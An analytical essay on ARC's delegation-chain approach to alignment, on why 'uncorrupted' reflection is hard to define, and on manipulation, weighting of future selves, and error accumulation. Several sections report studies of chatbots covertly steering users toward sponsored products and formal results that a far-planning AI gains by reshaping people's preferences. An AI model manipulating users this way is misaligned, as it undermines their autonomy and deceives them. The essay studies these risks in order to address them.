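Christiano explains this order of work in *returning to arc* (2026), where he announces his return as executive director. He still believes that explanations will let researchers define what they reward in terms of its causes, but ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a neural network does, but he gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than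 training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

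## Why "uncorrupted" is the hardest of the three words

Suppose ARC finds the explanations it is looking for. H₀ can then learn that the woman on tomorrow's camera is alive, that she has eaten and slept, and that she looks well for the ordinary reason that she is well. That is most of what H₀ needs to know to judge whether she is "safe" and "human", but H₀ still can't tell from it whether her judgement can be trusted. People in the delegation chain hand decisions to later people because those people will have had longer to think, so the chain fails if something has distorted their thinking in the meantime.

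Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation can't rule out what they call subtle manipulation, which changes a person's later conclusions without her noticing anything wrong. A person looking at herself a day from now can tell that nobody has shot her, but not necessarily that everything is going well. She may have talked to someone who cleverly led her to a position she wouldn't really endorse, or who played on her emotions in a way that will affect her later conclusions. Their exotic example is a virus that has few observable effects in the short term but completely changes her long-term values.

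A narrow reporter can only separate the explanation H₀ has in mind from everything else, which includes both pure chance and a clever plan that works for reasons she can't follow. The doppelganger was easier to catch because H₀ has a definite explanation of why a face looks the same two days running. Her explanation of why a person's opinions change over five years is less definite. People read things, talk to friends and get older, and an engineered change of mind fits that explanation about as well as one nobody engineered.

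Only an ambitious reporter could warn her about manipulation. Christiano and colleagues don't expect to get one, so they decide not to ask M about it.

### A thousand advertisements

Their substitute depends on manipulation rarely happening by accident. Most of what a person sees in a day pushes her values in no particular direction. Anyone who wants to push them towards a chosen conclusion has to search through many possible messages for one that works.

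In their example, a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for H₀ to watch. Five years later, H₀ decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. If M's goal is whatever she concludes after deliberation, M should help her. She can review her whole deliberation and find nothing wrong with it, so she has no way to reward M for warning her about the advertisement.

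Before she watches it, though, she could have seen many others. She doesn't understand how any of them would affect her values, so she hardly minds which one she sees, and she would delegate to any of the resulting selves equally willingly. M predicts what each of these selves would think of a world full of paperclips. It then goes by their average opinion instead of the opinion of the one self who happens to come about. If E is the set of later selves whom H₀ trusts equally,

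score(a) = (1/|E|) × Σ V(h, a), summed over every h in E

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After seeing any one of 999 of them, the later self would score the paperclip outcome at −1, but after seeing the one the marketer chose, she would score it at +1. The average is (−999 + 1)/1,000 = −0.998, so M should avoid the outcome. If M had used only the score from the woman who saw the actual advertisement, the result would have been +1. H₀ doesn't have to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone manipulated her.

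All 1,000 selves count equally because she can't tell the advertisements apart, so the method makes good use of her ignorance. But the method works only if few of the advertisements would convert her. If 600 of the 1,000 would, the average is +0.2 and M starts making paperclips.

Rare influences can also be good. An H₀ in 1780 who sees nothing wrong with slavery might pick up any of 1,000 pamphlets, only one of which would persuade her that it is monstrous. Of her later selves, 999 score abolition at −1 and one scores it at +1. The average is again −0.998, so it doesn't distinguish the pamphlet from the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues treat the average only as a presumption that an argument can overturn, and over a long chain of delegates she might change her mind some other way.

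### The same comparison in experiments

Randomised experiments already make this kind of comparison, but between groups of people rather than between one person's possible selves. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference, even if no participant noticed anything.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the products to promote as sponsored. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book if the promotion had no effect. In fact, 22.4% did with the search engine and 61.2% with the chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, participants'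 accuracy at detecting the steering fell below 10%. Someone who chose a sponsored book couldn't know whether she would have picked it anyway. Only the comparison between groups shows that the chatbot caused most of these choices.

People also misjudge influence when they know its source. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warning labels on a chatbot that flatters its users changed what people thought of it but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

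Asking the later self whether she stands by her view doesn't help much either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers objected to many of the ways an AI distorted their text, yet endorsed the text as reflecting their opinions. Warning some writers in advance, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraphs (23.1% without a warning) or preferred them to their own (57.8%). The researchers conclude that ignorance of the distortions is unlikely to explain the endorsement. Perhaps the writers accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose, which would be reasonable, but their endorsement alone doesn't show whether they did.

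Biased help with writing can change the writer's attitudes as well as the text. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI offered slanted suggestions for finishing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The information scientist Mor Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reports that the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote.

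These results make the everyday half of ARC's concession hard to dismiss, but they don't show that a narrow reporter would be useless. "Did somebody tell the chatbot to push certain books?" is a simple question with a clear answer. H₀ could ask it about a predicted self and decline to delegate to her if somebody did, which is easier than undoing an influence that has already worked. In these cases, H₀'s difficulty would be thinking of the question. The paperclip advertisement is worse because there may be no question H₀ understands that would reveal what it does to her.

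*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, is relevant to whether successful persuasion is rare. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

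The AI did this without finding one perfect message. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was held to the length and speed of human typing, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. So if all 1,000 of H₀'s later selves had talked to an AI arguing for the same policy, most might have shifted in the same direction, and their average would have shifted too. To detect the effect, M would need to include selves who had talked about something else, as the study's control group had. The average therefore depends on who goes into E.

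When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is far from a ten-second advertisement that takes over someone's life five years later. But each chat was a single conversation between strangers, and nobody had searched through millions of versions for the one with the most lasting effect on a particular person. The researchers say repeated conversations still need to be tested.

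Measuring beliefs can also miss part of the change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two kinds of effect can be uncorrelated. A later self could therefore report the same opinions to H₀ as before but behave differently.

We can't tell from the size of the measured effect which group ended up with the better view. The people who talked to the AI may have learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others far less accurate, and that participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. An experimenter can check claims about hospital waiting times against the record, but there is no such record for checking whether someone who has come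 to love paperclips has made a mistake.

### A thousand atmospheres

The best counterexample to this method is Christiano and colleagues' own case of the slightly altered atmosphere, in which people go wrong too gradually for anyone to notice. Suppose M considers many possible atmospheres and finds that people go crazy in most of them. The sane conclusion is then rare, so averaging would discard it as if it came from a manipulator.

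If only 10 of 1,000 atmospheres keep people sane, the sane selves might score some outcome at +1 and the others score it at −1. The average is then (10 − 990)/1,000 = −0.98, so M reflects the insane majority's judgment.

M could give some selves more weight than others:

score(a) = Σ w(h) × V(h, a) / Σ w(h)

If each insane self has a weight of 1 and each sane self a weight of w, the sane side wins when 10w is greater than 990, so w must be more than 99. In the case of the advertisement, the one converted self would need a weight of more than 999 to win. Giving anyone in a small minority a weight of 200 would therefore produce the right answer in both cases, but only because the two minorities happen to differ in size. If the marketer finds ten advertisements that work, the converted selves are 10 out of 1,000, just like the sane ones, and a weight of 200 lets them win. No rule based only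 on how many selves hold each opinion can get both cases right.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They model a person whose preferences can change, partly because of what an AI does, and ask which of those preferences the AI should serve. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He never wants to see conspiracy material beforehand, but always does afterwards. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe other stories, in some of which the influence looks desirable. The right answer may therefore not be recoverable from the formal structure, in which case somebody has to add it.

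### Who sets the weights

ARC's answer is that M should give more credence to what people conclude under the conditions they are adapted to. Where conditions must change, M can look for new conditions that are most like the old ones and introduce them slowly. It could also shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to limit the pace. Christiano and colleagues consider this a very different problem from manipulation because no intelligent opponent is involved, and they think fairly unsophisticated reasoning would be enough at first. They also don't consider it strictly an alignment problem, since humanity would face it anyway if technology changed its surroundings quickly.

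This rule handles both examples. Ordinary air gets nearly all the weight because people have always breathed it. The 1,000 advertisements are about equally familiar, so none gets extra weight, and averaging over them defeats the marketer.

Someone still has to decide which similarities count. The air in La Paz is about a third thinner than at sea level, and people live there happily. Air with 0.5% carbon monoxide is 99.5% the same as ordinary air and can kill within an hour. Physiologists can tell M to give the second difference more weight. Choosing these weights is mostly a matter of science, not a hidden theory of value, because everyone agrees that suffocating is bad.

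Corruption is harder to identify when it happens through the slow change that Christiano and colleagues describe. If observers can't see that anyone has gone wrong, a physiologist can't find out which gases are responsible unless she already has a measure of sound judgement to test people with. Without one, M can only be cautious and keep the air as it was, which in the case of air gives up almost nothing.

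Weighting by similarity can be a serious mistake when the conditions are social. Literacy is a recent invention that changed how people reason, and if M had set its weights by similarity a few thousand years ago, illiterate selves would have counted for far more than literate ones. A defender of ARC can say that M should let people learn to read slowly and see whether they like the result. That is sensible, and moving slowly also lets some groups adopt a change before others, so that people can compare them. But when the readers and the non-readers disagree about a moral question, the comparison doesn't settle whose opinion should count for more. Whoever gives the readers a weight of 99, or of 1, has taken a position on what good deliberation is. That is still value specification, though a much smaller task than writing down everything that matters.

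The claim that there is no opponent holds for a change in the air that nobody intends. But M searches through a vast number of plans for the one that later people will approve of most, and if a slightly different atmosphere would make them approve of almost anything, that search may find it. Averaging can't prevent this, because it already gives the wrong answer about atmospheres, so the preference for familiar conditions has to prevent it alone.

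An attacker can also work within familiar conditions. Friends, songs and sermons have long been part of human life, so a similarity rule gives them full weight. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that existing relationships can make text messages unusually persuasive. A marketer who knew that M gives less weight to unfamiliar conditions could therefore work through H₀'s oldest friend.

One could try to take the weights from somewhere neutral. Among the eight possible goals that Carroll and colleagues compare, one weights each version of a person by how likely she would have been had the AI done nothing:

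Σ P(θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ

where θ is a state of her mind and R_θ is how good things look to her in that state. Nobody has to decide which states are wise. Unfortunately, the AI also gives up on helping people to improve beyond what would have happened anyway, and Carroll and colleagues show that it may still influence them in unwelcome ways. In ARC's example the result is worse. If M does nothing, H₀ watches the marketer's advertisement, so her converted self gets practically all the weight. This is why ARC distrusts the default.

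Another of the eight goals uses no weights and lets the AI act only if every reachable version of the person thinks the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This blocks the paperclip plan, since 999 selves object. It also blocks a plan to protect H₀ from the marketer if the converted self objects, so one successful advertisement is enough to give the marketer a veto. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's possible selves disagree strongly enough, the only plan left may be to do nothing.

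### Whether a definition of manipulation would help

If M could identify the selves that somebody had manipulated, it could give them a weight of zero, and the counting problem would largely disappear. Several recent works define manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening her capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It also notes the question of how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

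These definitions are useful for designing experiments, because researchers can agree on clear cases and count them, but M still has to use judgement to apply them. A charity that shows a photograph of a starving child may be exploiting a vulnerability, or it may be helping people appreciate a good reason to give. M would need much the same knowledge to apply "capacity to reason" or "authentically" to someone after five more years and many influences as it would to apply "uncorrupted".

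Michael Klenk's indifference criterion, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses, is more promising. On this view, influence is manipulative if the influencer wants it to work but didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator need not lie or wish anyone harm. The criterion separates the pamphlet from the advertisement, although their numbers are identical. The pamphlet's author wrote what he did because he thought it showed why slavery was wrong, whereas the marketer would have shown H₀ whatever sold the most paperclips.

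It also makes part of the problem a question about causal history, which is what ARC's method handles best. H₀ can understand the question "Did somebody choose this because of what I would believe in five years?" even though she can't understand how the advertisement works on her. If M knows the answer, a narrow reporter should give it. Christiano and colleagues don't take this approach, and it wouldn't be enough by itself, because parents and teachers also choose what to say partly because of what a child will later believe. H₀ would have to ask whether the person was trying to show her a reason, and people disagree about what counts as a reason, though they wouldn't disagree much in the marketer's case.

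The criterion is awkward to apply to M, whose search could settle on a plan because people later approve of it, without anyone intending anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal study of the EU's AI law, lists several things that could be used to attribute an intention to such a system: its designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects suit M best, since M predicts them before it acts. A court would then ask whether the foreseeable effect was a harm. The study's own example is a platform that keeps people scrolling when they would rather leave. In one evening they miss doing a load of laundry, but over time they can lose years.

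None of these definitions covers the atmosphere, which has no aims and doesn't influence anyone in the social sense. The people breathing it still go wrong, so even a perfect test for manipulation would miss this half of what "uncorrupted" has to rule out.

### What would have happened otherwise

Averaging also assumes that M can predict what H₀ would have concluded after seeing a different advertisement. Such predictions are relatively easy when M is comparing its own possible actions, since it has to predict the consequences of each one anyway. But the marketer chooses the advertisement, so M must also consider worlds in which other people acted differently. Christiano and colleagues have the same doubt about questions about such worlds as they do about the "what if" questions in the delegation chain.

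"What if she had seen a different advertisement?" can mean several things. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 advertisements would convert her. If the marketer had picked one at random, she would have a 2% chance of conversion and the average score would be −0.96. If he had used his second choice, she would be converted anyway, and the score would be +1. If he had worked for a company that makes staples, she would think little of paperclips, and M would correctly reject the paperclip plan, but only because she had been manipulated into loving staples.

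Averaging over marketers with different products would tend to cancel the influences that pull her in different directions, but not the ones the marketers share. If all of them want her to care more about buying things, her later selves will agree that she should, and M will take their agreement as a sign that nothing went wrong.

An experimenter avoids this ambiguity by assigning treatments with a random number generator, so "what the other group saw" has a definite meaning. M can't run H₀'s next five years a thousand times, so it has to rely on its own model of the people around her.

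M may also understand less than the attacker. If it doesn't know that an attacker exists, it can't defend her. Christiano and colleagues think M more likely knows about the attacker in general terms but can't follow the details, much as a club chess player knows that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. They hope that the same general reasoning would also let M estimate what would have happened without the attack, which they call plausible but far from certain.

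They also consider it fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation. They had seen no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't say whether existing work on the subject would help. This leaves a considerable gap in ARC's case for needing only narrow elicitation, because that case relies on some other method to deal with manipulation, and the method ARC suggests may need a further discovery.

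### The judge and the people in the world

M has an incentive to manipulate people. It is supposed to gather money and influence for them to use later. That is hard in a competitive economy, and it may be much easier to make them delighted with whatever they get. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple setting, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once the AI has changed them. Suppose the changed person can be better satisfied over the long run than the unchanged one. Then an AI that maximizes her total satisfaction, judged at each moment by the preferences she has at that moment, will change her if it plans far enough ahead. In the conspiracy example, Bob rates the first act of influence at −100 and each later one at +100, so the AI is ahead after three steps.

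ARC's remedy is to separate the person who judges a world from the people who live in it, an idea that Christiano and colleagues take from earlier work on decoupled reinforcement learning. Suppose M can spend ten years building up resources or ten years making people easy to please. People in the first world rate their lives at 7 out of 10, and people in the second rate theirs at 10. If M goes by these ratings, it picks the second world. But suppose a woman from the first world judges both. She questions M about the second world, learns how its people became so contented, and gives it a 2, which M couldn't raise by making them even happier.

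The recursion is already decoupled in this way, because a single final delegate scores every action. M gains nothing by flattering the people in a world unless one of them becomes the judge. A judge from the second world, for example, might give her own world a 10 and the first a 3. Decoupling therefore protects the verdict only if the judge is sound, and H₀ can't tell a sound successor from one corrupted by an advertisement. The averaging is supposed to outvote corrupted judges, so decoupling still faces the problem of the weights.

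A sound judge can also be the wrong person to ask. Christiano and colleagues note that her preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was a poet he would hate it. If the earlier Derek is the judge, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, whereas the later Derek would say it should never have encouraged him. Neither has been deceived, and making one of them the permanent judge requires what Carroll and colleagues call a normative choice.

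Christiano and colleagues list this among several serious complications, but think the basic idea can probably work. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight of the goals they compare either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self's preferences should prevail.

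## Whether reflection needs a prior account of good reflection

Suppose nobody manipulates anyone: the reporter's answers are all true, nobody has picked an advertisement to change what H₀ will want, and people breathe the same air they always have. The last delegate in the chain then names the action she likes best, but H₀ may still wonder why that action should count as the right answer. The last delegate could live centuries in the future and care about things that H₀ would find pointless or repellent.

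Philosophers face a similar problem in explaining what is good for a person. Her actual desires are a poor guide, since she may want to drink a glass of petrol only because she thinks it is gin. Many philosophers therefore look to what she would want if she knew more. Loeb (1995) describes two prominent versions of this view, known as full-information accounts. For Richard Brandt, rational desires are those that would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". For Peter Railton, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. ARC's chain similarly relies on the last delegate because she has had a better chance to work things out, but it is not quite a full-information account, since no delegate has to know everything.

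### Whether anyone could be the ideal judge

In Brandt's procedure, as Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every available fact that could affect her desires. Velleman argues that there may be no single thing she would want after doing this, because she can encounter the same fact as a sentence, a picture or a number, what she ends up wanting can depend on which it is, and the facts themselves don't determine which form is correct. For example, someone deciding whether to buy a piano or give the money to a malaria charity could be accurately informed by reading how many deaths the gift would prevent or by watching a film of one child dying.

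The chain has this problem at every step, because each delegate asks M questions and M has to answer in some form. ELK would make the answers true, but two true answers could still lead a delegate to choose different successors.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. He doubts that one judge could know enough about all the lives a person might lead. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the paper by the writer Gwern, breaks the argument into many small steps, which come to roughly this:

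1. To rank possible lives without error, a judge has to know what each one is like.
2. She can learn some of this only by living the life, so descriptions are not enough.
3. If she lives the lives one after another and keeps her memories, the memories change what the later lives are like.
4. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she judges from a different standpoint each time, and her judgements may conflict.
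5. So no judge can rank all the lives without error.

For example, a woman who remembers ten years of touring with a rock band can't find out what convent life is like for a nun who has never lived anywhere else. Sobel also thinks that the human limits these theories remove strongly shape how people value things (quoted in Murphy 1999). An old friendship may be precious partly because nobody has time for very many of them.

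Gwern replies that the argument demands a judge who never errs, which no ethical theory could supply. For instance, if a bomb will go off when a certain computer program halts, there is no general method for telling whether the program will ever halt. Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest requirement about information might escape Sobel's criticism. The chain's requirement is modest, since H₀ compares versions of tomorrow, not every life she could lead, and she knows very well what her own days are like. Sobel's argument gives little reason to doubt steps of that size, but it is a bigger problem for the last delegate, who scores actions that will affect an enormous number of lives she has never lived. The last delegate also resembles the judge who keeps her memories, since whatever she happened to live through early on has influenced everything after it.

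Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common thought that people could evaluate their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. She concludes that a fully informed advisor's wishes may have no authority for the person being advised. One of her premises, as Norlin (1995) reports, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Another is that somebody able to appreciate every possible life from the inside would have to be very different from that person in character and concerns. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes a related complaint: full-information accounts deal badly with the question of what kind of person to become, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu's answer is to count her ideals among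 her motives.

The chain seems to answer Rosati's objection, since H₀ chooses H₁ based on what H₀ cares about, and her ideals can guide the choice. But trust doesn't always pass along a chain. A patient may trust her doctor, who trusts a colleague whom the patient would never have chosen. After thousands of steps, the last delegate may share very little of what H₀ cares about, even though every delegate was happy with her successor.

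### Why improve the judge at all

Some philosophers hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why they should then prefer her better-informed attitudes to the ones she has. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares her attitudes to a watch's readings. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so the watch can be wrong. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to charge the battery.

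Enoch argues that people usually improve a judge's conditions so that she will track some independent truth, but that on this view of value there is no such truth. He concludes that defenders of the view can't rely on the natural reason for idealizing and need a different one.

Sobel replied that subjectivists do have a reason to idealize. One candidate is that people want things for what they really are. If someone wants gin and mistakes petrol for it, correcting the mistake only connects the desire to its actual object. Another reply compares value with colour. Even if being red is just a matter of how things look to people, one can still insist on checking in daylight. Enoch restated his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The petrol reply seems right, but it covers only mistakes about means and objects. It doesn't explain why twenty years of further experience should give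 a person more authority over her ultimate aims.

ARC hopes that people can trust their future selves to judge well what should happen in the world. If there are independent facts about what is good, later delegates might be more likely to find them, and Enoch's challenge does not arise. Someone would then have to show that living a long time in safe conditions makes people better at finding such facts. If instead the last delegate's approval is what makes an action good, ARC needs a reason to listen to her rather than to a delegate halfway along the chain.

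A more modest interpretation avoids both questions. H₀ could hand on her decisions simply because she prefers that to having M act on her present opinions forever. People accept election results without believing that winning makes someone the best candidate. But voters can change their minds at the next election, while in the simple recursion H₀'s preferences count only in the choice of H₁. If she dislikes where the chain is heading by H₅₀₀, she can't withdraw her support.

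### When good reflection leads to different places

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that different reasonable ways of idealizing a person may give different verdicts, with nothing to settle which is authoritative. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build a world of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. The machines probably aren't conscious, and the being's reasons for valuing them involve concepts that Carlsmith can't represent. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has recognized something valuable or has become alien to him.

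He also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may regard the change as brainwashing, but after reading the book she would regard it as an insight. It is unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading the book. One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content. The novel passes, since its effect depends on its content. Love of one's hometown fails, because a child brought up elsewhere would have loved another town, yet few people consider this love a distortion.

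Carlsmith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same person can arrive at different values depending on what she reads and experiences, in what order, and how she settles conflicts among her own attitudes.
2. The facts alone don't determine the right procedure. They don't tell her, for example, how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition.
3. Her present attitudes don't determine it either, because they conflict. Treating them as final would also leave her unable to discover that she had chosen a bad procedure.
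4. If the right procedure is the one she would choose after ideal reflection, the definition is circular. A successful brainwashing can also leave its victim approving of the brainwashing.
5. So no procedure has authority over her independently of her own choice to give it authority.

The chain starts with a person's present attitudes and improves them a little at a time, as a middle way between relying on those attitudes and relying on her ideal ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, very probably Christiano, defended this approach; Carlsmith's reply praises the 2012 post in which the commenter had sketched such a process. He hoped that very small steps, each approved at the step before, would avoid the danger of choosing an arbitrary procedure that endorses itself. But he thought the simple version of the idea would quickly lose its value. Once people had dealt with the most obvious and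 urgent problems, such as extinction risk, they would still have to decide which kinds of idealization are best. He also accepted that every such decision, even an apparently simple one, involves a value judgement. A person isn't a single coherent entity, and different procedures could balance her conflicting desires differently.

People whose values change in small steps can still end up far apart. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. None of this is unreasonable, and on most days he would gladly have let his next day's self make his decisions. But if he had met someone else, he might now have quite different values.

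The length of the chain is also arbitrary. Carlsmith considers defining a person's good as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years of checking one another's reasoning, then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. ARC would run the chain "for a long time" and calls the final delegate H_limit. The name suggests that later delegates eventually stop changing their minds, but ARC gives no proof that they do. If they don't, the answer depends on when M stops the calculation.

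A person's possible selves may still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would want to maximize the amount of helium in the universe or spend their lives eating bricks, and he thinks this kind of agreement can be a useful guide. Another commenter warned against treating convergence as a safe bet. Someone with no firm views mostly stands to gain from reflection, but someone already confident about what she values could lose it to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary.

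Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether people have settled preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once her preferences change or conflict across contexts. If H₀ would pick one successor when she is rested and another when she is tired, T(H₀, h) depends on when M queries her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. M could then begin work without knowing where anyone's reflection ends. But the negotiators would have to decide what a good assistant does when its user is about to read the egoist novel.

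### Judgement outside the conditions that shaped it

In Carlsmith's examples, every version of a person may be thinking well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries instead that human judgement may fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as a trained model can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Most people believe that each person should have one vote. Suppose someone could make a million copies of herself overnight. If every copy votes, she can outvote a city, but if they share a single vote, a million people have lost theirs. People might eventually find a good answer, but they might also feel sure of a bad one, because the feeling of certainty developed in a world where nobody could copy herself. A delegate who is confidently wrong, unlike one who is confused, has no reason to slow down and ask for help.

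The novelist R. Scott Bakker calls such situations "crash space". He argues that people's mental shortcuts work only while the systems they rely on stay stable, and that people who redesign their own brains change their relation to everything at once. He thinks even a seemingly harmless change, such as a widespread ability to erase painful memories, might be disastrous.

ARC raises a version of this concern in its altered atmosphere case, where its remedy is to change people's conditions slowly. That is sensible if people can set the pace, but Wei Dai's concern is hardest to answer when they cannot.

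### People already live this way

ARC's general reply is that everyone already depends on a chain of this kind. People make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they can reach good conclusions only if each of these selves passes things on well enough to the next. ARC compares this to a bucket brigade. Small errors could accumulate and make the process fail, but ARC considers this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. It admits that it is "not at all clear" whether the chain leads somewhere good, but says the question is basically the same without AI. Later people will also have better tools and many generations in which to grow, and if they can't work out what to do, ARC thinks there is no real hope of a solution.

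This can be called the parity reply. Its premises are that people already entrust their values to a series of later selves, that they reasonably do so without a theory of ideal reflection, and that ARC's chain consists of the same kind of steps. Its conclusion is that the chain adds no new risk of this kind and needs no such theory either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee. A student doesn't ask for a theory of ideal reflection before going to university, although she knows that university will change her.

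How much small errors matter depends on how often they happen. Twenty years of daily steps is 7,300 steps. Suppose each step has a probability ε of a wrong turn that nobody ever corrects, and that this probability is the same every day and independent of what happened on the other days. The share of chains still intact after 20 years is

(1 − ε)^7,300

About 48% of chains are intact if ε is 1 in 10,000, and about 93% if it is 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and a person couldn't tell these two rates apart by watching her own life, because most years contain no wrong turn at either rate.

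Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all people never take a wrong turn and the other half do so at a rate of 2 in 10,000. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but about 62% of chains now stay intact, because the errors are concentrated in fewer of them. People can also make the same error together. If a new ideology leads everybody astray in the same week, nobody is left to argue against it.

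In ordinary life, people do recover from many of their wrong turns. Friends object, children grow up and disagree, or a plan fails so badly that its author has to think again. Suppose a person who is on course goes wrong with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each day, and a person who has gone wrong finds her way back with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The share of people on course then settles at

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%

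and stays there however long the chain runs. Without recovery, the share would fall towards zero. Much of people's confidence in their future selves may therefore depend on recovery, and the parity reply holds only if recovery works as well in ARC's chain as it does now.

### Whether AI changes the odds

AI could change how fast a person develops. Suppose people change ten times as much in a day, and both wrong turns and recovery become ten times as fast. The share on course is still 91%. But some kinds of recovery can't easily speed up. For example, a child takes about twenty years to grow up and tell her parents that they were wrong. If wrong turns become ten times as common and recovery doesn't speed up, the share on course falls from 91% to 50%.

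ARC answers that people can still grow as gradually and carefully as they did before AI. M doesn't have to hurry anyone, and H₀ can refuse successors who have changed too much. This is an advantage of letting her choose, but other people's choices may put cautious people at a disadvantage. If one firm's managers accept implants that improve their memory, its competitors may have to accept them too, even if everyone would prefer that nobody had them. ARC recognises this pressure by making it a priority to keep cautious people competitive. The pressure would push many chains in the same direction at once and leave fewer people in a position to object.

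The range of options changes even more. ARC says its chain differs from ordinary life only in that an AI also asks people which tomorrow they want and acts on their answers. This difference could be enormous, because a person in ordinary life chooses among a few options and gets roughly the tomorrow that follows, while a person in the chain gets her favourite of all the tomorrows M is considering.

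Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible successors has taken a wrong turn, and such a successor always looks better to H₀ than the others. If she gets a successor at random, her risk is 1 in 10,000. If M offers her 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one has taken a wrong turn is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and she will choose that one. Her chance of getting through a week without a wrong turn is about 1 in 1,100.

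Wrong turns surely won't always look best to H₀, and choice can also help. If she can recognise nine in ten wrong turns and chooses at random among the remaining candidates, her risk falls to about 1 in 100,000, and 93% of chains are intact after 20 years instead of 48%. The effect of choice depends on whether the successors she rates highest are the wise ones or the ones who appeal to a weakness in her judgement. Ordinary life offers little evidence about this, because nobody has ever chosen who they will be tomorrow from a set of candidates.

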